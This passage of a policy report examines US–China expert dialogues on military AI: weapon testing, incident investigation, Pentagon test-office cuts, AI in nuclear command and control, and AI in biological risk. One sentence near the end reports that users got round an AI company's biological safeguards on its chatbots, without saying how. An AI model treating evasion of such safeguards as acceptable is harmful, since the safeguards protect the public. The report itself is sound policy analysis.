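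The average rate is also misleading because an enemy can choose when to attack. A captain who learns that the boat fails in spray will wait for spray, so the rate that matters in war is the one in the worst conditions an opponent can arrange. This is a good argument for retesting a system before each move to a new environment, and for using red teams to look for such weaknesses before an enemy finds them.

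### Investigating an accident in a way a rival would trust

The hardest proposal is that governments and international agencies "should consider" standards for investigating "high consequence incidents" in exercises or operations. The standards would specify which incidents require an investigation and whether it could take place outside the country concerned. They would also cover access to secret information, repairs, and how much to disclose.

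The former senior official thought this was one of the most practical parts of the guidelines, but also explained why it is difficult. China would not let the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates civil accidents, examine a Chinese military system, and the official did not expect Washington to be any more open. An incident might be a death or the loss of a major asset, from a tank to a ship. The other country would want to know that someone had found the cause and that the weapon would stay out of service until its owner had repaired it.

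A state that investigates itself has a motive to lie. It may call a deliberate attack a malfunction to escape retaliation, or hide a real malfunction to avoid revealing a weakness. Its rival therefore has to judge how likely the official explanation is to be true, and testing records affect that judgment.

A state can more credibly blame a malfunction if it has disclosed its weapon's specific faults than if it has claimed near perfection. Suppose that before the incident, Blue-Land's analysts put the chance that Green-Land would deliberately shoot down an aircraft that day at one in 1,000. If Green-Land has always claimed that its weapon misfires in only one of 100,000 such encounters, and the weapon then kills a pilot, a deliberate shot is 100 times more likely than a malfunction. If Green-Land had instead disclosed beforehand that the weapon misfires once in 100 encounters when the sun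 is low over water, and the incident happened in those conditions, a malfunction would be ten times more likely than a deliberate shot.

Few militaries would want to publish such a record, because an enemy could exploit the weaknesses it reveals, for example by attacking at dusk. Cryptography could partly solve this problem, although none of the 22 practices mentions it. A military can compute a digital fingerprint of a test report, a short code that changes if anyone alters the document, and give its rival only the fingerprint. After an accident, it shares the report, and the rival checks that the two match. This proves that the report existed before the accident, but not that it was truthful. A government could also deposit fingerprints of several contradictory reports and share only the convenient one, so the two sides would have to agree on a single report for each system.

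Proving that a model has been repaired raises the statistical problem again. Retraining produces a new model, so engineers need another long run of trials without failures, including many in the conditions that caused the accident, before they can claim it's safe. A rival would have to take their word for those trials too, unless it could watch some of them.

Other groups have made similar proposals. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), suggest that the two governments discuss what should happen when one country's autonomous ship collides with the other's, so that each could tell accidents from intended uses. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing forum that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss encounters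 at sea. They find that such forums last when they meet regularly, have a narrow scope and benefit both sides. The Chinese and European experts in Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* wanted to clarify whether responsibility for unintended harm lies with the algorithm, its operators or the people overseeing them.

A forum could build trust by starting with minor collisions in which nobody died and neither side has much to hide. Serious cases will be harder. After the Minab strike, the Pentagon went almost nine months without releasing its findings even to the American public.

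### American testing policy since December 2024

The Pentagon manual took effect on 9 December 2024, the same month the experts finished the white paper. Both texts cover realistic data, human operators, monitoring after deployment and attacks on the model. American participants in the dialogue had met Pentagon officials that spring, so ideas could have passed in either direction, but the overlap may reflect what testing specialists already agreed on.

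The manual is more exact than the white paper. It has testers watch for "data drift", a gradual change in the information a system receives, and support ways of switching a misbehaving system back to an earlier version. It has no section on sharing results with other countries. It also excluded generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, until testing procedures for them matured, so the white paper's practice on language models covered a subject the manual had left for later. In February 2025 the Department of Defense added its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*, which covers testing during development.

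Three months after that, Hegseth cut back the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which had written the manual. The director oversees trials that the armed services run, and reports to both the secretary and Congress. Hegseth ordered the cuts in a memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), arguing that the office had "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), the memo reduced the office from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader.

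The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the results a year later. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff took on more programmes than they could handle, some in fields they did not know, and lost access to test data for about two months. A letter to Hegseth from Democrats in Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), quotes further figures from the audit. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and the number of programmes under oversight from 265 to 173. (The 126 counts posts, some of them presumably vacant, which would explain why it exceeds the number of staff.)

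These cuts affect all weapons, not only those with AI. The services still run their own trials, but with less independent supervision, and the people running a weapon programme have the strongest reasons to be satisfied after a few trials without failures. Staff at the test office told GAO that the services could avoid some tests by using a faster purchasing route, the "middle tier". By February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 programmes on that route. It had also missed a congressional deadline to report on the effects of the reorganisation, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

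Another change bears more directly on the white paper's practice of publication. According to the Democrats' letter, all the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026. The public and foreign militaries had been able to learn from these reports which weapons had failed their tests. Removing them saves little work and takes away some of the evidence that would help a rival believe an American account of an accident.

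The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate. The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive requirements not set by statute. It also ordered that the newest AI models reach its forces within 30 days of public release. The strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which is close to the opposite of the precautionary principle. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth called such barriers "operational risks" and said the department was "blowing up these barriers".

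There is a serious case for moving quickly. Old models may be less reliable than new ones, and a military that tests for two years may field obsolete software. The strategy also wants operators to try systems continuously and report back within days, which partly resembles the white paper's continual testing. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the strategy but think many of the old barriers were overdue for removal.

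Their objection concerns capacity. A military that wants 3,000 clean trials of each new model within 30 days has to run 100 a day, or 1,000 a day if it tests ten environments separately. Automated tests can do this for questions with known answers, but not for an unmanned boat in bad weather or a staff officer's reaction to a persuasive but wrong recommendation. Kane and Chaudhry note that the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight in May 2026 without a matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure. A presidential memorandum in June made the assurance of AI systems one of its four pillars but assigned no office or money to it.

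GAO's October 2026 review of the Pentagon's "responsible AI" policy suggests that this gap is real. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* lists 378 reported uses of AI across the department. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), the division responsible for the policy had filled three of its ten posts, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the policy's plan remained incomplete. GAO also questioned ten officials about particular AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The sample is small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but continuous monitoring is one of the few points on which the Pentagon's guidelines, its test manual and the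 white paper all agree.

A memo on defences against drones, which Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026, shows how speed and careful testing can be partly reconciled. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than ten days, and approving officials have to reuse another service's test results when commanders face the same threat. Pooling results gives everyone more trials, but the results mislead when the threat is the same and the surroundings are not, as with the boat in the winter strait. The memo lets a service repeat a safety review if a material change creates a new risk, so the protection this offers depends on whether officials count a new climate or a crowded city as a material change.

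The department has also been slow to reform its testing rules. In December 2025 GAO recommended bringing testers into programmes earlier and testing in repeated cycles, including with "digital twins", detailed computer models of a weapon. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The Democrats' letter says the Pentagon had addressed none of the recommendations by August 2026.

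### What outsiders know about Chinese testing

Much less is known abroad about how the People's Liberation Army tests its AI. CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, which predates the white paper, concluded that Washington knew "very little" about how robust Chinese testing was or what procedures China had to prevent accidents. In the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, Jacquelyn Schneider similarly complained about the shortage of Chinese policy documents.

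CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reports that Chinese experts worried about weak military standards, weak testing and evaluation, and how the PLA collects and manages its data. They also doubted the PLA's ability to build trustworthy AI, a problem that CSET says the US military appears to share. Specialists who want more money for testing have a reason to describe the present system as poor, so these complaints do not establish how the PLA tests a particular weapon.

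This makes any comparison lopsided. The public evidence on American testing includes audits, staff numbers and a missed deadline, but critics of Chinese testing can cite mostly concerns that other people have raised. The PLA may be more or less careful than the Pentagon. The Chinese experts who helped write the white paper accepted testing throughout a system's life and publishing the testing criteria, but they could not commit the PLA to either.

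The publication practice might be the easiest place for the two militaries to start, because some of the documents on its list don't describe any particular weapon. One example is the criteria a military uses to grade the severity of AI accidents. Publishing them would reveal little to an enemy and would help each side interpret the other's accident reports. Otherwise, one military might report the loss of a drone as a "serious" malfunction, and the other might think a pilot had died.

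## Nuclear command and control: the P5 roundtables and the fail-safe workshops

The INHR/CNAS white paper calls on militaries to list their worst possible AI errors, above all in strategic command. Two other sets of talks deal with nuclear command itself. In the P5 roundtables, Chinese, French, Russian, British and American experts discuss AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In the fail-safe workshops, Americans and Chinese discuss how each country could search its own nuclear systems for weaknesses. Washington and Beijing already agree that a human should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so both sets of talks are largely about the steps before that decision.

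### Where AI could enter

American doctrine gives nuclear command five functions. Officers manage the forces, plan for their use, monitor the situation, help the president decide, and carry out the decision. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who took part in the earlier talks, describes them in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). He adds that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and that a "staggering number" of ordinary sensors and networks feed into them or could do so. AI could therefore enter at many points:

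| Point | What AI might do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Pick out missile launches in satellite and radar data | It reports an attack that is not happening, or misses a real one |
| Data fusion | Combine sensors and intelligence reports into one picture | One wrong input distorts the whole picture, and nobody can see which |
| Decision support | Propose options and estimate their effects | A leader short of time accepts bad advice |
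| Communications | Route messages around damage and detect intruders | Faked orders get through, or the software blocks a real one |
| Targeting | Find submarines and mobile missiles | A rival fears for its forces and prepares to fire first |
| Launch | Fire without a human order | Nobody can correct the mistake |

A false warning is more dangerous when there is less time to check it. Some countries' plans allow launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land, so a leader may have only minutes to check. In a slower crisis, staff may have days to find the error.

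Mistakes can also spread from one system to another. Suppose an image recogniser on a patrol aircraft labels an ordinary convoy as mobile missile launchers. A fusion program counts the convoy as evidence that the enemy is dispersing its nuclear forces, a language model includes this in the morning summary, and a planning tool raises its estimate of an imminent strike. The president's advisers see three reports that seem to confirm one another but all come from one mislabelled image. Shanahan expects automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, to make such errors worse in a crisis. He worries especially about systems outside the formal nuclear network, because leaders may not know that AI shaped what they are reading. He wants staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. The chatbot error that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese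 ship in 2026 spread in a similar way.

Christopher Ford, who performed the duties of US under secretary of state for arms control in 2020, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026) that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff set up a unit in 1982–83 that explored jamming Soviet military networks and injecting false signals into them. He assumes that such attacks remain possible and that AI may make them easier. Governments would presumably also use AI to detect such attacks. A false alarm could convince a government that it is about to lose control of its missiles and must fire them immediately, while a missed intrusion might leave it unable to fire at all.

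Targeting software can unsettle a rival before anyone uses it in combat. Qi Haotian fears that a state might use its nuclear weapons before it lost them, a risk that applies mostly to submarines and mobile launchers. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, reports that Chinese analysts fear American AI surveillance could find China's launchers on land and at sea. Ford worries about American submarines, which hide in the open ocean. Russia and China keep theirs in defended waters near home, where an enemy has a smaller area to search, so Ford cannot tell which side would lose more.

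Experts disagree about how far AI has entered NC3, partly because they count different things. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, though he thought it almost certain to enter neighbouring systems. Five months later Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, surveyed official, technical, media and industry reports and listed Chinese radars, early-warning platforms and bombers that use AI. Her American list is mostly maintenance, testing, planning and diagnostics, some of it on NC3 equipment. Technical and industry publications may describe what a product could do, so her lists are better evidence of where militaries want to use AI than of where they already use it.

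### The P5 experts' roundtables

The roundtables grew out of the Normandy Manifesto, a 2019 appeal in which Nobel peace laureates and other thinkers warned that nuclear war might begin by intent, incident or accident. The convenors are the Strategic Foresight Group (SFG), an Indian think tank, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a Swiss foundation that trains diplomats and officers. Before the first meeting, they consulted the five countries' disarmament ambassadors in Geneva. According to SFG's *Roundtable on Global Security and Catastrophic Risks*, Chinese, French, British and American experts attended that meeting, held in the French city of Caen in 2022, but no Russians did. Russians attended the next one, in Geneva in March 2023.

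The Normandy region hosted the Caen meeting, and the Swiss foreign ministry supported the one in March 2023. Strategic Foresight Group's *P5 Roundtable on Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2023) names the long-term supporters as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

AI took up only one session of the third roundtable, in December 2023, but the convenors found the discussion so useful that they devoted 2024 to the subject. In an online meeting that June, the experts discussed why their governments avoided it. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024) lists confidentiality, competition, a belief that the technology was immature, and "even denial that there were any risks" as reasons. The five governments had not agreed on a joint declaration that humans would keep responsibility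 for nuclear decisions. The experts thought the governments still could, since each had already said this, alone or with two of the others.

The experts also worried that an aide might use AI to compile a leader's briefing and lack the skill to question the result. A pledge to keep a human "in the loop" would not cover this risk.

The fourth roundtable took place in Geneva on 5 and 6 December 2024, three weeks after Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed human control. SFG describes the participants as political leaders, military officials, strategic experts and AI specialists from all five countries. The main account is the convenors' summary, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025). It reports that the experts expressed "several conflicting views" and states that it "is not a consensus document".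 It does not identify who disagreed about what, so a sentence that begins with "the experts" could reflect the view of a broad majority or of a few confident speakers.

Their recommendations include these measures:

- **For each country alone:** fail-safe reviews, regular audits of AI in NC3, protection against hacking and false signals, and centres of expertise on AI.
- **For the five together:** testing standards for AI in NC3, AI terms in the P5's nuclear glossary, a channel for reporting doubts or malfunctions quickly, and guidelines against AI that might start a pre-emptive strike automatically because it predicts an attack.
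- **For political leaders:** nuclear doctrines that explain the role of AI, regular meetings of senior officers and diplomats, and a mandate for the experts' track of the official P5 process to take up the subject.

The national measures are the easiest to carry out, because they don't require countries to trust each other. The guideline on pre-emptive strikes has a large gap. It would forbid software from starting such a strike by itself, but not from persuading a leader to order one.

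The natural place to send these ideas was the official P5 process, in which senior officials from the five governments have met occasionally since 2010, most recently in New York in October 2026. None of the governments has described the discussions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell whether AI came up.

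The main funder, the Future of Life Institute, also has its own policy on the subject. Two days before the convenors published their summary, the Institute and SFG issued a joint proposal, *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), which called for regular technical meetings of the P5 and a senior meeting at least every two years. The Institute also partnered with the Federation of American Scientists on a February 2026 roundtable about AI and nuclear risk, summarised in the Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Because SFG co-wrote both the framework and the summary, they are not independent support for the same ideas, though none of this shows that the funder shaped what the P5 experts said.

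### Should neural networks stay out of military systems?

The strongest claim in the convenors' summary is that no military system, and especially no nuclear one, should use neural networks, the kind of AI behind image recognition and chatbots. Their reason is that the technology is "unpredictable, non-deterministic, and is not safe for use in warfare". They would allow rules-based software, such as a route planner, to support decisions if commanders also have other sources to compare it with.

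Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024) gives a different account of the same meeting. It accepts that a country might use "probabilistic AI" to detect threats or support decisions, provided there is another source of input. Most such AI now relies on neural networks, so the joint summary rules out what SFG's text allows with a safeguard. This leaves it unclear whether the experts wanted a ban or a second source. The joint summary also calls transparency "critical", while SFG calls it ideal but hard to implement, because the verification it needs does not look practical soon.

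Once engineers have trained a neural network and fixed its weights, it gives essentially the same output for the same input, so the objection that neural networks are non-deterministic is mostly wrong. Chatbots vary their answers because their makers add randomness to the choice of words, which a military could switch off. A better objection is that learned systems are unpredictable, which makes any of them hard to test.

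This matters most for attack warning. No country has ever faced a nuclear missile attack, so engineers would have to train a network on missile tests, space launches and simulations. Testing would also be difficult. To show that its warning software raises a false alarm less than once in ten years, a military would need about 30 years of testing without a false alarm, by the rule of three. It could replay old sensor data faster than real time, but recordings of the same sky repeat the same conditions, and it would have to restart the test each time it retrained the model.

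Excluding neural networks would not end false alarms. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system that contained no neural network reported five American missiles after mistaking sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. Rules-based software does offer a better chance of tracing a fault and repairing it without changing everything else.

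A total ban on AI in military systems is also too broad to have any chance, because it would cover software that predicts when an aircraft part will fail as well as the computer vision in Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind its targeting software. It would conflict with current policy in both the United States and China. The Pentagon has a 30-day deadline for fielding new models, and China's leaders, according to Yuan, see the "intelligentisation" of their forces as a key part of a modernisation programme that runs to 2035. A ban would also face the verification problem that Kahl described.

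Rules-based software is also hard to separate from neural networks. A rules-based planner may take its list of targets from a neural network that labels satellite images, so the network's mistakes can end up in its plans. A ban on neural networks in nuclear systems would have to cover the sources of such inputs too, including the ordinary intelligence systems that Shanahan worries about.

A narrower rule would be easier to defend. Under it, no warning that depends on neural networks alone should start the process of deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. This is close to SFG's version. Governments could adopt it without withdrawing any weapon, and it would apply where the testing problem is worst. But unlike the broader ban, it would not restrain AI in conventional war, which Ford considers the more serious danger.

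### Ford: the greater danger is conventional war

INHR published Ford's essay in March 2026. He calls the Biden–Xi statement "low-hanging fruit", because few leaders would want to give a computer the authority to start a nuclear war. The exception he knows of is Perimeter, a Soviet system also called "Dead Hand". It was apparently designed to launch the remaining missiles if sensors confirmed nuclear strikes on Soviet territory and contact with the General Staff was lost, though by some accounts a crew in a bunker would take the final step. Ford believes Russia still has it in service.

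He is more favourable to AI that advises a president, which he judges by whether it would improve on the advice a president has now. As far as he knows, an American president facing a nuclear attack would have a limited set of prepared options and a few minutes to choose. If the president wanted to spare a city or add a target, staff could probably not redraw the plan in time. Software might redraw it in time and estimate how many civilians each version would kill, which would leave more room for moral judgment.

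The best evidence against this comes from Ford's own essay. He cites press reports that Israeli officers using a targeting program called Lavender sometimes acted as a "rubber stamp", and that operators of Maven simply pressed "Accept" again and again. He cannot say whether the reports are right. But a president with five minutes has even less chance to check an estimate than those officers and operators had, and a precise casualty figure could make a limited nuclear strike look more manageable than it is. Ford's case is strongest when the president has already asked a specific question, such as how to spare a city. It does not cover advice on whether to fire, and Ford expects machines to be bad at judging what will deter an enemy or provoke one.

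Ford's most controversial suggestion is that there may be some logic in letting AI fight by itself for "damage limitation", the attempt to destroy as many enemy nuclear weapons as possible once an all-out nuclear war has begun. Speed would then matter more than psychology. He compares this to a warship switching its defensive guns to automatic when several missiles are approaching, but admits that it would hardly fit the Biden–Xi statement. A person would still have to decide that all-out war had begun, probably using the same warning systems that might be wrong. Once the software was firing, leaders would also find it harder to stop the war before every weapon was gone. Chinese planners would also worry that software able to destroy their missiles at top speed in an all-out war could do so in a surprise attack.

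Ford worries more about AI in conventional war between nuclear powers than about any of this. Their leaders have to win the conventional war without provoking a nuclear one, and some targets matter to both aims. For example, a command post may direct both ordinary troops and nuclear missiles. Software trained to win battles would rate it as an excellent target, but the enemy might take its destruction as the start of a nuclear attack.

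Suppose that in a war over Taiwan, American software ranks targets by how much each strike would weaken China's conventional forces. Near the top is a bunker that directs missile brigades on the coast. The bunker also relays orders to nuclear units, but Beijing keeps that role secret, so it is missing from the database. Ford cites a report that an operator using Maven can approve 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. At that rate, the operator has 45 seconds to consider the bunker instead of two minutes. An hour later, Chinese commanders cannot reach some of their nuclear forces and have to decide whether the United States has begun to disarm them.

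Ford argues that all three major nuclear powers could respond to such a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. The American nuclear review of 2018 and Russian guidance from 2024 allow for this. He also quotes 2004 guidance to China's missile forces on "nuclear coercion" in a losing conventional war, though Beijing maintains it would never use nuclear weapons first. Yuan reports that Chinese analysts also list the mixing of conventional and nuclear systems among the ways AI could increase the risk of nuclear use.

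Ford has no data for comparing the two dangers, and he mainly asks for more study, including game-theoretical simulations. Frequency still supports his argument, because a war would involve thousands of conventional targeting decisions, any of which could hit the wrong bunker, while leaders would seldom face a decision to launch. Perry World House draws the related conclusion that AI's military consequences depend more on how organisations use it than on what any one model can do.

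One remedy would be a list of sites that software may not propose as targets without a senior officer's approval. To make the list complete, each government would have to tell its rival which command posts serve its nuclear forces, and it might prefer to keep them hidden. It might also claim that an ordinary headquarters had a nuclear role to protect it. But a military could start an incomplete list from its own intelligence, without any agreement, and even that would catch some mistakes.

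### Sun: red lines for each step

On the Chinese side, Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua fellow who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, calls a complete ban on AI in NC3 "unrealistic" in the June 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues. He writes that both countries should consider AI's possible benefits. He proposes dividing nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios into steps, from deployment to the final decision, and looking for the risks and acceptable red lines in each.

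Sun does not say where to draw the lines. Automatic launch is an obvious candidate for prohibition, while software that schedules repairs may need no rule. Early warning falls between the two, where a requirement for a second source would fit. Shanahan similarly thinks AI can help with warhead design and weapon safety at little risk, but that careful study may show that some uses are so dangerous that governments should forbid them.

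However, Sun also expects little openness about nuclear forces in the near term and advises against rushing into substantive military talks. Officials cannot easily set limits for each step of nuclear command if neither side will describe its steps. Unofficial experts can do some of this work without secret information by using a generic model, because every nuclear state has to detect and assess threats, decide how to respond and transmit orders in some form. But they would not know which real systems their limits affect.

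Sun would also ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the human-control principle, and later extend it to other strategic systems with a strong deterrent effect. He suggests that Track 2 participants begin by defining which systems those are.

Perry World House suggests that such rules could last because armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement made now would apply to systems that keep changing for years rather than months. The Pentagon is trying to speed up adoption with its 30-day target for new models, although nuclear systems may well remain slower than the rest.

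### The fail-safe workshops

A government can carry out a fail-safe review without sharing the result. The United States completed reviews in 1990–92 and 2022–24, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out its own. NTI's partners in the US–China talks are the Grandview Institution, a Beijing think tank that hosts the talks, and the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), a Seoul-based group of former officials and experts.

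The first workshop took place in Beijing in October 2024, with current and former Chinese officials and experts. Vocabulary was again a problem. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025), "fail-safe" does not translate easily into Chinese, and participants compared four possible versions. One meant preventing a loss of control over nuclear weapons, and another meant managing the consequences of a nuclear weapons accident after safeguards had failed. Participants preferred to borrow from Chinese military terms, which they thought leaders would find more precise than academic ones.

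They agreed that every nuclear-armed state would benefit from a review by its own retired scientists, officers and defence officials, without foreign inspectors. AI came up as a reason for urgency. Together with cyber threats and new weapons, it could leave leaders even less time to decide. The group discussed several possible steps, including:

- policies against using nuclear weapons first
- ways to destroy a missile after launch
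- checks on the reliability of staff
- measures to give leaders more time
- sharing early-warning data on ballistic missile launches

Some of these steps have risks. A signal that can destroy a missile in flight could correct a mistaken launch, but an enemy who stole the code could use it to disarm a country. Shared warning data could help a government recognise a false alarm, but in a crisis the government might not believe data from the country it suspects of attacking.

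The second workshop, in October 2025, had a more senior American team, including the former senator Sam Nunn, the former energy secretary Ernest Moniz and a retired admiral who had commanded US nuclear forces. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Pathways to Facilitate Global Fail-Safe* (2025) describes side meetings with China's foreign ministry and the Communist Party's International Department. Participants agreed that talks could cover the weaknesses that AI, cyber tools and space systems might create in nuclear forces, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue*. The convenors planned to move to Track 1.5 and to seek a joint statement from the two governments or the P5. The Chinese side also invited Americans to a 2026 arms control forum hosted by China's defence ministry.

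The third meeting, planned for about October 2026, took place in Beijing on 9 and 10 November. Christine Wormuth, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and a former US Army secretary, led the team, which included Rebecca Hersman of GovAI, a research centre on AI policy. By then, AI had become a separate topic. Participants compared views on how it might create new nuclear risks and how fail-safe practices could adapt, according to NTI's *NTI-Led Delegation Advances U.S.-China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue in Beijing*. They also worked on principles for reviews, though NTI did not announce a finished set.

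The workshop summaries are firmer evidence of agreement than the convenors' summary of the P5 roundtable. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN) calls them "agreed summaries" in *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, and they list what participants agreed. Agreement was easier to reach because a fail-safe review doesn't commit a government to anything in front of its rival. In February 2026, Grandview also joined NTI, APLN and two European groups in a statement, the European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use*, which names AI in attack warning, threat assessment and decision-making as a source of danger.

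Reviews suit the AI problem because the most important information is secret. A team with the right clearances could do the study Shanahan wants, tracing every place where AI affects what a leader sees, without telling Beijing or Washington what it found. The team would need both retired missile officers and people who understand machine learning. The report would not reassure a rival that never saw it, but the rival would still benefit if the review prevented an accidental launch.

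The main weakness is that governments do not have to act on the reviews. The American government took several years, under two administrations, to carry out the recommendations of 1990–92, most of which remain classified. The 2025 work plan includes persuading Washington to act on its 2022–24 review and encouraging China to begin one. A year later, participants were still discussing how to encourage governments to conduct reviews.

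### What human control has to specify

The convenors of the P5 roundtable write that more work is needed to define the human element so that judgment stays "meaningful". Official texts differ in scope. Biden and Xi referred to the decision to use nuclear weapons. In a 2022 paper quoted by Shanahan, Britain, France and the United States promised human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions. The word "informing" extends that promise to the warning and the briefing as well as the order. Saalman finds it still unclear what China means by human control.

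A meaningful pledge would have to specify how much time the human has to decide. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. Staff need eight minutes to confirm the warning and seven to prepare options, and the forces need five to carry out an order. That leaves the leader ten minutes. If AI cuts all the staff work to five minutes, the leader has 20. But if commanders use the faster software to demand an earlier answer, the leader gains no time. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate decision-making" while staying subordinate to humans. The P5 experts feared that acceleration. A useful pledge would reserve the saved minutes for the leader. A government could go further and rule out launch on warning, which would remove the deadline.

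The human also needs independent sources of warning. Suppose a satellite system and a radar network each raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on the same day once in a million days, or about every 2,700 years. But if a tenth of each system's false alarms come from a shared cause, such as a faulty AI model or corrupted data, both will be wrong together on about one day in 10,000, or every 27 years. The second source then gives much less protection, although the leader still sees two warnings that agree.

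| Errors of the two systems | Both wrong on the same day |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | Once in about 2,700 years |
| One-tenth from a shared cause | Once in about 27 years |

The safeguard in SFG's account, "another source of input", should therefore mean different sensors, data and software. Two summaries written by the same language model are closer to one source than to two. Disclosure rules like the one Shanahan proposes would help a leader notice when summaries come from the same model.

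Finally, people at each stage need the right to refuse. A leader must be able to reject every option on the screen, so the options should always include waiting. If nobody answers, the system should do nothing, which is the opposite of how Ford describes Perimeter. An officer who calls an alarm false also needs protection from punishment. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him over his paperwork, which could discourage other officers from making the same call.

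Militaries can measure whether this right exists in practice by planting false warnings in exercises and counting how many the officers reject. Officers who reject nine in ten cut the false alarms reaching the leader to a tenth, while officers who reject one in ten pass on nine-tenths of them with a human's approval attached. The INHR/CNAS white paper calls for tests of human supervision but gives no measure of success, and the rejection rate would provide one. A government could publish its rate without revealing how its warning systems work, though few would want to publish a low one.

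## AI and biological weapons: two sets of US–China recommendations

Two organisations from the earlier talks also work with Chinese experts on biology. INHR, whose dialogue with CNAS produced the white paper on testing, published 20 recommendations on AI and biological risks in December 2025. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which runs the fail-safe workshops, holds separate biosecurity talks with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), and the two have issued a seven-point joint statement. Both texts recommend that governments make sure companies selling synthetic DNA check what they sell and to whom.

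### How AI could add to the danger

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), a summary of a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts in Washington, describes two dangers. General chatbots may make dangerous work easier for people without training, and biological AI models may expand what trained scientists can design.

Chatbots and biological models need different safeguards. A company can train its chatbot to refuse dangerous questions and watch for suspicious accounts. A biological model produces sequences or structures, and a request for a better vaccine component may look much like a request for something harmful.

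The 2026 assessments of the first danger are fairly reassuring about terrorists. Buchanan, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Biosecurity 2026*, summarise a March workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Participants expected that individuals and small groups would still find a usable weapon too difficult to make, even with AI, because producing an agent is only one of several hard steps. They also thought that almost no terrorist organisation wanted one. Most want dramatic attacks that the public immediately connects with them, whereas an outbreak may go unnoticed at first and be hard to trace. The exceptions are apocalyptic groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin, a chemical agent, in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Participants thought such groups were few, and too small to have the necessary resources. These are expert judgments based largely on cases from before modern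 AI.

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that people had got round the biological safeguards on its chatbots, including some meant to keep out users in certain parts of the world. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, the users were working scientists and Anthropic did not assert that they intended harm. The episode doesn't show whether a chatbot could help an untrained person get closer to making a biological weapon.

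The findings on biological models concern detection more than weapons. The Congressional Research Service cites a warning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US standards agency, that AI could design dangerous DNA sequences that current screening tools would miss. But AI designs are predictions until someone makes and tests them, and many may not work.

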